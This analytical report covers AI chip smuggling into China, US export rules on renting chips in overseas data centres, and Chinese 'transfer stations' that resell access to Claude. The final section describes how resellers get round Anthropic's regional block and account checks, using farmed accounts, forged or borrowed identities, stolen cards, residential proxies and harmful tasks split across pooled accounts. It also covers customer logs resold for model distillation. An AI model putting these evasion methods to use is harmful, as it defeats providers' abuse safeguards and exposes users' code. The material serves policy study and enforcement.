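Faisal adds up four federal cases to reach $974 million: $510 million of servers that Super Micro insiders allegedly sent to China in spring 2025, $300 million in the Earthmade case, $160 million in Houston and $3.89 million in Tampa. The total is a poor measure of the overall trade because it combines different kinds of figures. The Tampa figure is money received, the Houston figure includes exports that failed, and the Super Micro figure covers about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted much longer.

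Grunewald and Fist tried to measure the trade itself. They estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They split smuggling into two pathways and broke each into factors, such as how many vendors sell banned chips and how many chips a vendor sells in a year.
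2. They gave each factor a range of values, based on press reports and online listings.
3. They weighted the two pathways by probability and combined them into one distribution.

The inputs from online listings are rough. The researchers searched three Chinese platforms and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one platform stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying listings by average stock gives 68,400 chips in servers and 30,000 on cards, or close to 100,000. But the stock figures came from a minority of sellers on an informal forum, some listings were probably fake or for counterfeits, and different sellers may have been advertising the same chips. The count also leaves out the biggest deals, which would never appear on a public forum. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy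 and likely unreliable" and treat it mainly as proof that a market exists.

Six news outlets reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The reports also suggest that smuggled chips arrived within weeks and cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States. If the controls had made chips scarce, buyers would have had to pay a large premium.

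The same researchers had earlier estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median is eleven times as high, mostly because journalists had found more cases. An estimate that changes this much with new reporting should be read as an order of magnitude. The working paper is also inconsistent about its confidence, since it says the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips but gives a range that starts at 10,000.

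Court papers published since then make the bottom of the range look less likely. Company-1 spent $2.5 billion with Super Micro over 2024 and 2025. At about $266,000 a server, the price in the purchase order that CRN saw, that would have bought about 9,400 servers, or 75,000 chips. Newer servers cost more, so the actual number would be lower. But if most of the servers reached China, this one buyer could account for tens of thousands of chips.

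Smuggled chips make up a smaller share of China's total computing power than their raw numbers suggest. Grunewald and Fist estimate that they supplied between 1% and 40% of the capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For running models, the median was 6%. The rest came from Chinese chips and weaker Nvidia chips that were then legal to export.

### Why prosecutions undercount

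Officials can only charge people they find, and they have few ways to find them. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly prevent BIS from investigating freely inside China, where the smuggled chips end up. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Open-source researchers used weapons captured by Ukrainian soldiers to trace smuggled chips to Russia, but there is no equivalent source for chips in a Chinese data centre.

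Prosecutors also have to show that a seller broke the rules wilfully, so a distributor that accepted a customer's unconvincing story may never appear in a criminal court. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee urged it to charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to look into clear warning signs. That would cover negligent intermediaries, which criminal law mostly misses.

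Investigations are also slow and can fail. Charges in the Zheng case came two years after the tip, and a decision excluded key evidence in one of the five American prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed. Because of the delay, the charges filed by late 2026 are better evidence of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 than of smuggling at the time prosecutors announced them.

### A licence for five countries

The Commerce Department's main response is the November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which moves the official check closer to the sale. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

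Three of the four American cases in the table involve Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Under the new rule, government officials would have received an application for the Thai order that named the end user. The Earthmade shipments would have needed a licence even for the destination on their labels. An exporter who lies now has to deceive an official before the goods leave, in an application that names a buyer whom officials can visit.

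Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption spares American cloud companies with data centres in the region, but somebody has to check that the American buyer is real. Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both American companies. The rule also does not cover false buyers in countries not on the list, such as the Japanese company in the Super Micro case, or sales within the United States.

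This will mean more paperwork and delays for honest customers in the five countries. The case for treating these countries as a group rests partly on trade figures. Grunewald and Fist report that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, although only 300 AI companies had been founded in Southeast Asia since 2013. Those figures are suggestive at best, because a sale booked in Singapore may go to a data centre somewhere else, and a foreign cloud company can run a large data centre in a country with few start-ups. The criminal cases are stronger evidence. In early 2025, for example, Singapore's authorities arrested three people over $390 million of servers shipped to Malaysia.

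### Enforcement money and the sellers' objections

Reviewing export licences takes staff, so the controls depend partly on the budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist calculate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases that year exceeded that amount. Its total budget was $191 million in 2025. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026 and $450 million for fiscal year 2027.

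The maximum penalties are already severe. In the Tampa case, each count of violating the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and each smuggling count up to 10. Grunewald and Fist estimate that several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. Longer sentences would add little deterrence while the chance of being caught stays low, so their proposals focus on getting information about violations. They want Congress to pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US stock market regulator does, and a Senate bill of April 2025 proposed such a programme. The Thai order supports the idea, since an anonymous informant gave BIS the emails.

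Nvidia has disputed both the scale of smuggling and the need for new duties. As late as December 2025 it called reports of smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro co-founder charged with smuggling $2.5 billion of AI tech*. Three months later prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, which included an account of replica servers in a warehouse. Nvidia's better argument is that illicit trade is "a burden on our business, not a benefit", since diversion exposes the company to tighter rules. Grunewald and Fist warned in 2025 that widespread smuggling might lead BIS to restrict sales to important transit countries, and BIS imposed such restrictions in November 2026.

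Even with a common interest in stopping smuggling, each company has a reason to wait for the others to act, because a seller that investigates every buyer spends money and loses orders to one that does not. Some chip companies already verify customers' addresses, forbid resale by contract and audit their distributors. Grunewald and Fist doubt that this will reduce smuggling much, because most of it happens after the distributors have sold the chips. They propose that Nvidia and other chip makers demand the same checks from every distributor. This would be a flow-down duty, which a seller must impose by contract on the next seller in the chain. Under their proposal, BIS would also require a notice each time a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. If such a rule had also covered sales inside the United States, it would have produced a record in the Tampa case of supercomputers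 going to an estate agent.

Nvidia is under pressure to go further. In October 2026 US officials reportedly highlighted gaps in its due diligence (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). EconoTimes reported that the company said on 30 November it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and its board. That reporting line would matter most if the officer had to overrule the sales staff.

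### Chips that prove where they are

Grunewald and Fist propose that chip designers add software to AI chips so that an owner can prove a chip is outside China. They call this location verification.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a signature that only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but not mainland China. A slow reply is inconclusive because a poor connection could also cause it, so the method needs trusted servers reasonably close to the declared site.

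A replica server with a genuine serial-number sticker would fail this test because it has no working chip to sign the reply. If a smuggler disconnected the real chips, the missing replies would show which serial numbers were unaccounted for and which exporter had shipped them. The check would work only if owners had to reply regularly and someone followed up when they didn't.

Chip makers have reasons to resist location checks. Foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its whereabouts to an American company or government, and hackers could attack any new channel into a data centre. A narrow design would address some of these concerns. The owner would run the check, and the reply need not reveal what the chip is computing or let anyone switch it off. Customers would still have to trust that the software did nothing else, which is easier if outside experts can inspect it.

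The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require location checks on chips without a new law. Grunewald and Fist suggest making periodic proof of location a condition of export licences, and the five-country rule has greatly increased the number of sales that need a licence. BIS did not include a location check among the changes it listed when it published that rule. Even a perfect check would confirm only that a chip is in Malaysia, and a customer in China could still be using it over the network.

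## Renting restricted chips through clouds abroad

A company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia by renting servers that a data centre's owner has installed there. The company logs in over the network, uploads its data and code, runs the chips for days or months, and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips this way even if it could not lawfully buy them.

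### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export law developed around goods that cross borders, and BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 left cloud computing outside it. The law firm Wiley explains the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export occurs when hardware leaves the country, or when someone abroad receives software or controlled technology. A foreign customer who only uses software on another company's server, and cannot download it, receives neither the software nor controlled technology.

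Under this reading, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips but could rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them without one. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies dates from November 2023. Some exporters had doubted whether it was still in force, because the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations and BIS then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it was, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

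The same guidance allowed data centres that had obtained chips without the required licence to keep using and servicing them until further notice, provided they were "bona fide operators". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS did not define the term, so operators had to judge for themselves whether they qualified.

### The servers in Jakarta

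The best-documented rental involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* traced how the company had gained access to about 2,300 chips in Jakarta from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Other outlets' accounts all rest on that investigation.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of them for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation*. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. The chips stayed in Jakarta, contrary to PC Gamer's statement that they "made their way to China", and the arrangement was legal only because they stayed there.

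According to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, Indosat agreed to buy the racks in mid-2024, only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech to use them. INF Tech's founder is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, and people familiar with the talks said university representatives attended.

| Company | Role | Whom it dealt with | Why its part was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
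| Nvidia | Chip maker | Aivres | A sale to an American company is not an export |
| Aivres | Reseller | Nvidia, Indosat and INF Tech | Exports to Indonesia did not need a licence |
| Indosat | Buyer and host | Aivres and INF Tech | BIS did not treat renting as exporting |
| INF Tech | Tenant and end user | Aivres and Indosat | It never received a chip |

Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The US government put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 over claims that it had worked on military supercomputers. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on the list. Because Aivres is an American company, it could still buy from Nvidia.

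INF Tech is not on the Entity List, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports a concern that blacklisted companies could use the same route. A host that checked its tenants' names against the list would catch a blacklisted company that signed its own contract but miss one that rented through an unlisted start-up.

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the sellers had to hide the end user, and used false papers and a warehouse of replica servers to do it. In the Jakarta deal, the reseller and the host both knew who the end user was and had no legal reason to hide it. A duty to identify the customer would therefore not have stopped the deal. The government would have needed a rule about which customers a host may serve.

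### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total for how much restricted computing power is rented through clouds abroad. BIS did not say how much was involved when it issued its November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best evidence is a handful of reported deals, and the largest is much bigger than the one in Jakarta.

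The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a report that ByteDance was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. The committee also cites a report that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres, but it doesn't give the number of chips.

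The committee wants to ban this kind of access, and it relied on press reports. The ByteDance figure is about a quarter of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. If the report is right, a single lawful contract supplied computing power comparable to a large part of the illegal trade.

Aolani reportedly owned only about $100 million of hardware before the deal. A cloud company that takes on 25 times its existing hardware for one customer is closer to buying chips on that customer's behalf than to renting out spare capacity, and a seller could tell this from the size of the order.

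### The November 2026 rule

BIS's rule on remote access still applies the licence requirement to moving or transferring the chip, and does not treat renting as exporting. The requirement depends on whether the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score based on how many operations a chip performs per second and the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales covers only chips that score below 21,000, and Blackwell chips score higher. Fewer than 600 Blackwell chips therefore cross the threshold, and the Jakarta servers contained about four times as many. A similar deal would now need a licence both because of the tenant and because the chips would go to Indonesia.

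According to Morrison Foerster's analysis, several details of the rule make it harder to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site. A host that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask who the tenants will be.

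Other parts of the rule are weaker:

- **Existing rentals.** Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a host that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to one that is content with the chips it has.
- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts computing for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large services of this kind. The same chips can also train a language model, so a host would need to know what its tenant was computing as well as who the tenant was.
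- **Separate hosts.** The threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group of them. It does not add up what one company rents from unconnected operators.

The rule also requires overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This duty matters more now than it would have in Jakarta, because Chinese tenants used to have little reason to hide, but those that might be refused a licence now have a reason to sign through a company registered elsewhere.

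Data centre operators also face uncertainty about earlier deployments that served Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of those deployments "contestable". Hosts that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now have to defend contracts they thought were lawful. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). The government is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms may still change.

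It is unclear how vigorously the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will enforce the rule. BIS will have to judge licence applications and investigate violations, but it took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The announcement came days after the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, which rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies.

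### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced in April 2025. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a companion bill. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still waiting for a Senate vote in mid-November. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

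The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the U.S. government control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would add remote access to these powers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then require licences for remote access and penalise violations.

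Under the bill, Commerce would have to write rules before any rental was banned. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the likely economic effects, but would not need their approval.

The bill's definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" but leaves the standard of proof for crimes unchanged. This seems to allow civil penalties for careless hosts, including those that the November rule's knowledge test might miss.

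The Act would also cover chips inside the United States. The November rule applies only when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company renting servers in Virginia. A separate rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but that is a weaker control than requiring a licence.

A new law would also give BIS a stronger legal basis. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) argues that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access. A data centre operator challenging the November rule in court could argue the same.

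Cloud companies built their compliance systems on the understanding that computing power is not an export. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, warns that the bill could significantly disrupt those systems. The November rule has already cast doubt on that understanding for data centres abroad, so this warning now applies mainly to clouds in the United States.

The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that two House members proposed in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That could help a large provider that wants to report a suspicious customer, but it would do little about a host like Aolani, because the customer it would be reporting accounts for most of its business.

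### Is renting as bad as selling?

Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, says China should not be able to dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The Select Committee similarly argues that export controls can keep a chip out of China without stopping a Chinese company from using it to train its best models. That access would undermine the controls if they are meant to slow Chinese AI development.

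The argument for allowing rentals is that officials and hosts can still act on the hardware. Officials can ask to inspect a data centre in Jakarta, whereas BIS cannot investigate freely in China. The 90-day deadline for existing rentals also depends on hosts being able to end contracts, whereas nobody can switch off a smuggled server.

However, a tenant that has finished training a model can download it and keep it after the contract ends. The host may also be unwilling to cut the tenant off. In Jakarta, that decision would have fallen to Indosat, which had spent about $100 million with this tenant in mind. Rental is therefore safer than sale mainly when someone other than the host can order the rental to end, and does so early.

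Opponents of restrictions also warn that Chinese customers would move to non-American providers. This is a strong objection to any rule that covers only American cloud companies, since Indosat is not one. It is weaker against the November rule, which is tied to the chips and so also applies to foreign hosts. To avoid that rule, a provider would need chips that US law does not control.

The obvious alternative supplier is the Chinese technology company Huawei. According to the Select Committee, US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and its leading chip is roughly comparable to Nvidia's older H100. If those figures are right, Chinese companies could not quickly replace the computing power they rent. Over several years, though, losing access would give them a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve, which the controls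 cannot prevent.

The Select Committee also wants Congress to treat remote access to advanced models like an export, because Chinese companies can reach American models through APIs hosted abroad.

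## Transfer stations: resold access to Claude and other models in China

Transfer stations let customers in China use American models without a subsidiary or data centre abroad. For a small payment in yuan, a station passes their requests to Claude through an account registered somewhere Anthropic does business. Anthropic keeps Claude off the Chinese market for national security reasons, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, and it checks phone numbers, payment cards, ownership and sometimes faces. Yet resellers in China charge far less for Claude than Anthropic does. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the fullest explanation of how they do it in a 2026 study.

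### A chain of specialists

The trade starts with account merchants, who register accounts in bulk or buy them. Others supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards, or study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse.

Qian reports that AI tools can forge IDs good enough to pass identity checks on major platforms, and that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the checks in person. The claim about recruits is based on informal conversations and desk research, but there is a documented precedent. Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to verify that each user is a different person, led to a black market where scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. People who sell images of their faces may not realize that a buyer can also use those images to open financial accounts in their names.

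The transfer station's operator takes customers' money, forwards their requests, spread across a pool of accounts, and replaces the accounts that Anthropic closes. Some customers use the access themselves. Secondary resellers buy it wholesale and resell it to individuals, which puts another seller between the end user and Anthropic.

Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes much the same chain. Lenhard came across the trade as an engineer at an AI gateway, a service that routes requests to models, and followed a Chinese forum where operators discuss their methods. Some of the accounts offered there come from consumer applications built on a developer's model, such as coding tools. The application's maker becomes an intermediary without knowing it, and the model's developer sees only traffic from that maker.

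Qian writes that almost nobody runs the whole chain, and Lenhard found that many operators run both the account pool and the relay. Either way, when Anthropic shuts down one relay, the account suppliers and customers remain available to the next operator.

Transfer stations also break Chinese law. An AI service in China has to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment, but Qian finds that most transfer stations skip these steps and go unpunished. The risk of punishment grows with the size of the business, which may be one reason the market has so many small sellers.

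### Who buys

According to Qian, customers include university professors and students, tech workers, hobbyists, companies that route internal work through a relay, and app makers who build products on resold access. Claude is especially popular with programmers, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, even though Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish capable models of their own.

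Large companies want access too. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around the block. An engineer at either company who uses Claude to fix a bug is breaking Anthropic's ownership rule, but that is very different from training a rival model on Claude's answers, known as distillation. A joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named transfer stations among the routes that Chinese AI companies used for distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

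Nobody has surveyed the buyers. Qian relies on informal conversations and public discussions. A Lawfare column describes the same mix of users and the same discounts, but it follows Qian's account so closely that it adds little independent support. Most buyers are plausibly ordinary programmers, students and small firms, but a few commercial buyers could still account for much of the traffic.

### How the price falls

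Developers charge for API use by the token, a fragment of a word. Qian found that a transfer station usually charges one yuan for tokens that Anthropic lists at one dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of about 86%. Qian says discounts generally range from 70% to 90%.

Some sellers go much lower. Among the 49 relays that Lenhard tracked, the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to almost 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60, which is just under two cents per dollar of credit. Lenhard's post gives the rate as 13 cents, but the 0.13 is evidently in yuan.

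Qian explains the low prices with a trade saying, "one fish, three meals," meaning that the operator profits from the resale, from short-changing the customer, and from the customer's data.

Resellers' margins depend on getting access for less than list price. A $200 monthly Claude subscription includes an allowance that would cost far more at per-token prices, and an operator can divide it among several customers. If the operator charges one yuan per dollar of usage at list price, it recovers the $200 once customers have used about $1,400 worth of tokens. That is plausible given Qian's account of the gap between subscription and API prices. At the cheapest rate Lenhard found, customers would have to use about $11,000 worth of tokens in a month for the operator to recover the same amount. Pooled subscriptions can therefore explain the usual discount, but probably not the deepest ones by themselves.

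Free credits do not explain the low prices either. A new API account came with $5 of credit, which resells for about 70 cents at one yuan per dollar, so farming credits is worthwhile only if registering each account costs pennies.

Fraud better explains the lowest prices. An account paid for with a stolen card costs the operator almost nothing, so the operator can resell access at almost any price. Lenhard also describes abusers who pay with a real card and reverse the charge after using the service. Qian could not establish what share of the supply comes from fraud.

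The discount is smaller than it looks when operators secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, or run up the number of tokens. Operators sometimes run up tokens unintentionally. Developers charge much less for text that an account has recently sent, because the model can reuse its earlier processing. When a relay moves a customer to another account, that processing can't be reused, and the customer pays full price for the same text again. Qian suspects that some operators do this on purpose, but an outsider can't easily tell.

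The evidence for these practices varies a great deal:

| Practice | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a subscription among customers | Public discussions that Qian followed; relay software converts subscriptions into API access | Well supported |
| Farming sign-up credits | Lenhard dealt with it as an engineer; Qian describes it too | Well supported |
| Reselling unused allowances or company and student discounts | Public discussions that Qian followed | Reported, not measured |
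| Stolen cards and reversed payments | Reported by both Qian and Lenhard | Probably real; share unknown |
| Running up tokens | Follows from the way relays rotate accounts | Effect clear, intent unproven |
| Selling customers' logs | Claims by Chinese developers; datasets of unknown origin | Unverified |

### The logs

Every request and answer sent through a transfer station passes through the operator's server, where the operator can keep a copy. When the customer is a programmer using a coding assistant, the copy may contain their company's source code, a long record of the model working through a problem, and the solution the programmer accepted. An AI company would normally have to pay skilled people to produce training data of that quality.

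Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that the logs are the real business and that cheap access only serves to attract customers. If so, operators could sell access at a loss and still make money, which would be another explanation for the lowest prices.

The evidence does not prove that transfer stations systematically harvest and sell users' data. Qian found datasets of Claude's reasoning circulating openly with no clear source, but anyone with an ordinary account could have collected them. Qian writes that systematic harvesting and sale "remains unverified", but later in the same study that users' data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets. The first statement fits the evidence better. One widely used relay program includes a prompt-audit feature, which suggests that an operator needs no special skill to look through its customers' requests. This would make selling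 the data easy, but it does not show that operators do so.

The forum posts Lenhard cites are also inconclusive, because they all come from one anonymous account whose owner may be exaggerating. They describe an industry worth billions of yuan, intermediaries who specialise in distillation, and distillers who have made millions.

If operators do sell logs, account checks cannot stop companies from using them to distil Anthropic's models. A company that distils a model directly has to send a huge number of requests, and that volume may expose it. A company that buys logs would send no requests itself, so Anthropic would have no account to ban and would see only thousands of programmers asking questions about real projects.

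Customers also have reason to worry. Some Chinese developers warn that leaked prompts could be used for fraud or blackmail, and some have built their own relays so that strangers don't handle their code.

### Counting the relays

The security firm Team Cymru made the largest measurement in 2026, when it searched the internet for servers running relay software. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later passed 80,000. The initial 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company held more than about 11% of them. All but 58 ran one of two related programs.

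These figures count servers, not businesses or customers. One operator may run many servers, while a programmer may run one for private use. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies commonly use this type of software to store repeated queries and cut their bills. Cimpanu also reports that Team Cymru examined a sample of 100 servers and found that they relayed traffic mostly from China to Western AI services. The rise from 10,867 to 80,000 may be due as much to longer searching as to growth in the trade.

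The traffic figures are more informative. Team Cymru looked closely at one cluster of relays hosted in the United States:

- More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays.
- Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.
- Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4.

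The cluster averaged about 13 addresses per relay, which suggests the relays were small businesses, although a single address can belong to a whole office or a secondary reseller. Traffic sent directly to Anthropic was less than 1% of what customers uploaded to the cluster. Much of the rest may have gone to other developers, or to Anthropic through further relays.

Those 17 relays sent 58 times as much data as they received. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but ordinary programming would produce a similar ratio. A coding assistant typically resends the conversation and relevant files at every step and gets back a few lines of code. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of distillation.

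Team Cymru could not read the prompts or the answers, so it could not say what any customer was doing. Cimpanu reports that some clusters looked like distillation attacks and others like attempts to get around regional bans.

Other estimates of the trade's size rest on even less evidence. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports rapid growth. Qian points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026 and hints that Chinese users are the reason, but Singapore's wealth and many technology companies could also explain it.

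### What Anthropic can and cannot see

When a user splits a harmful task across a relay's pooled accounts, the steps are mixed in with other people's work, and no single account's history shows that they belong together. Anthropic does look for patterns across accounts. It once used Clio, its system for analysing conversations in bulk, to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and banned them. Spam is easy to detect because the requests resemble one another. Qian argues that someone who deliberately varied the requests would be much harder to find.

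The relay operator, however, controls only where requests are sent. Whoever runs Claude still receives each request sent to it and can refuse it, so Qian overstates the case in writing that the operator, and not the developer, controls the running of the model. When the operator diverts a request to another company's model, the customer is not using Claude at all.

A transfer station's operator knows who is behind a request, because its software keeps a list of users and bills each one separately. Customers pay through WeChat or Alipay, so those payment companies also have a record of the transaction. Neither the operator nor the payment companies have a duty to tell Anthropic who the customer is, and Qian judges that the Chinese government is not especially motivated to stop the trade.

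Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to spot account abuse in Asian time zones, and that it planned to remove the system because it had developed other detection methods. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the company has also worked to disrupt the proxy networks that serve China.

Team Cymru has given developers the addresses of the relays it found. Blocking them would help until the operators moved. Seven of the 26 commercial sponsors of the most common relay program sell residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections. These requests appear to come from homes, so developers cannot catch them with a list of server addresses.

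### When a ban deters

Bans are still Anthropic's main way of punishing resellers, and a simple calculation shows when they hurt. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an account costs a reseller $20 and brings in $10 a day. The profit from the account is the daily income times the number of days it survives, minus the cost:

profit = $10 × days − $20

The reseller breaks even after two days. It loses $10 if Anthropic bans the account on the first day and makes $80 if the ban comes on the tenth. Anthropic can deter this reseller only by closing its accounts within two days on average.

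Now suppose the reseller wants to keep one account running for 180 days and replaces it immediately after every ban:

| Days before each ban | Bans in 180 days | Spending on accounts | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | $3,600 | $1,800 loss |
| 2 | 90 | $1,800 | $0 |
| 4 | 45 | $900 | $900 profit |
| 10 | 18 | $360 | $1,440 profit |
| 30 | 6 | $120 | $1,680 profit |

If Anthropic cut its detection time from ten days to four, it would ban two and a half times as many accounts, but the reseller would lose only about a third of its profit and would carry on. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of deterrence without the time each account survived, which Anthropic's published totals do not include.

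The average must also include the accounts that Anthropic misses. If Anthropic closes nine accounts out of ten after one day but the tenth survives for 30 days, the ten accounts together cost the reseller $200 and bring in $390. The reseller would nearly double its money even though Anthropic caught 90% of its accounts within a day.

The cheaper an account is, the less time a provider has to ban it before the reseller breaks even. An account that costs $1 because it runs on a stolen card breaks even in under two and a half hours. Selling logs would also shorten this time by raising what each account earns per day.

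Identity checks make each account more expensive for a reseller, which gives Anthropic more time to find it before the reseller breaks even. If a borrowed face cost $30, about the top price for the iris scans, a $20 account would cost $50 and Anthropic would have five days. So an ID check can be worth having even when a reseller can defeat it. The reseller could also put less traffic through each account to avoid notice, but an account earning $5 a day would need four days to recover its $20 price.

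Faster bans harm some honest customers, because Anthropic has very little evidence for judging a day-old account. In the second half of 2025, users appealed 52,000 of Anthropic's bans and won about 1,700 appeals, or 3%. The success rate rose to about 10% in the next half-year, as bans multiplied, while users appealed about the same share of bans. This is consistent with Anthropic wrongly banning more people as it banned more accounts, though it may instead have become more lenient with appeals.

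### The demand, and the money

The strongest objection to tighter enforcement is that the block itself creates the market for resold access. A programmer in Shanghai who wants to pay Anthropic's full price for a lawful purpose cannot do so. Qian compares this to China's internet censorship, which created a thriving trade in tools to get round it. The block sends honest customers to the same sellers as malicious ones and exposes their source code to strangers. If Anthropic sold Claude in China, many of the honest customers could buy directly, and the remaining relay traffic would be smaller and more suspicious.

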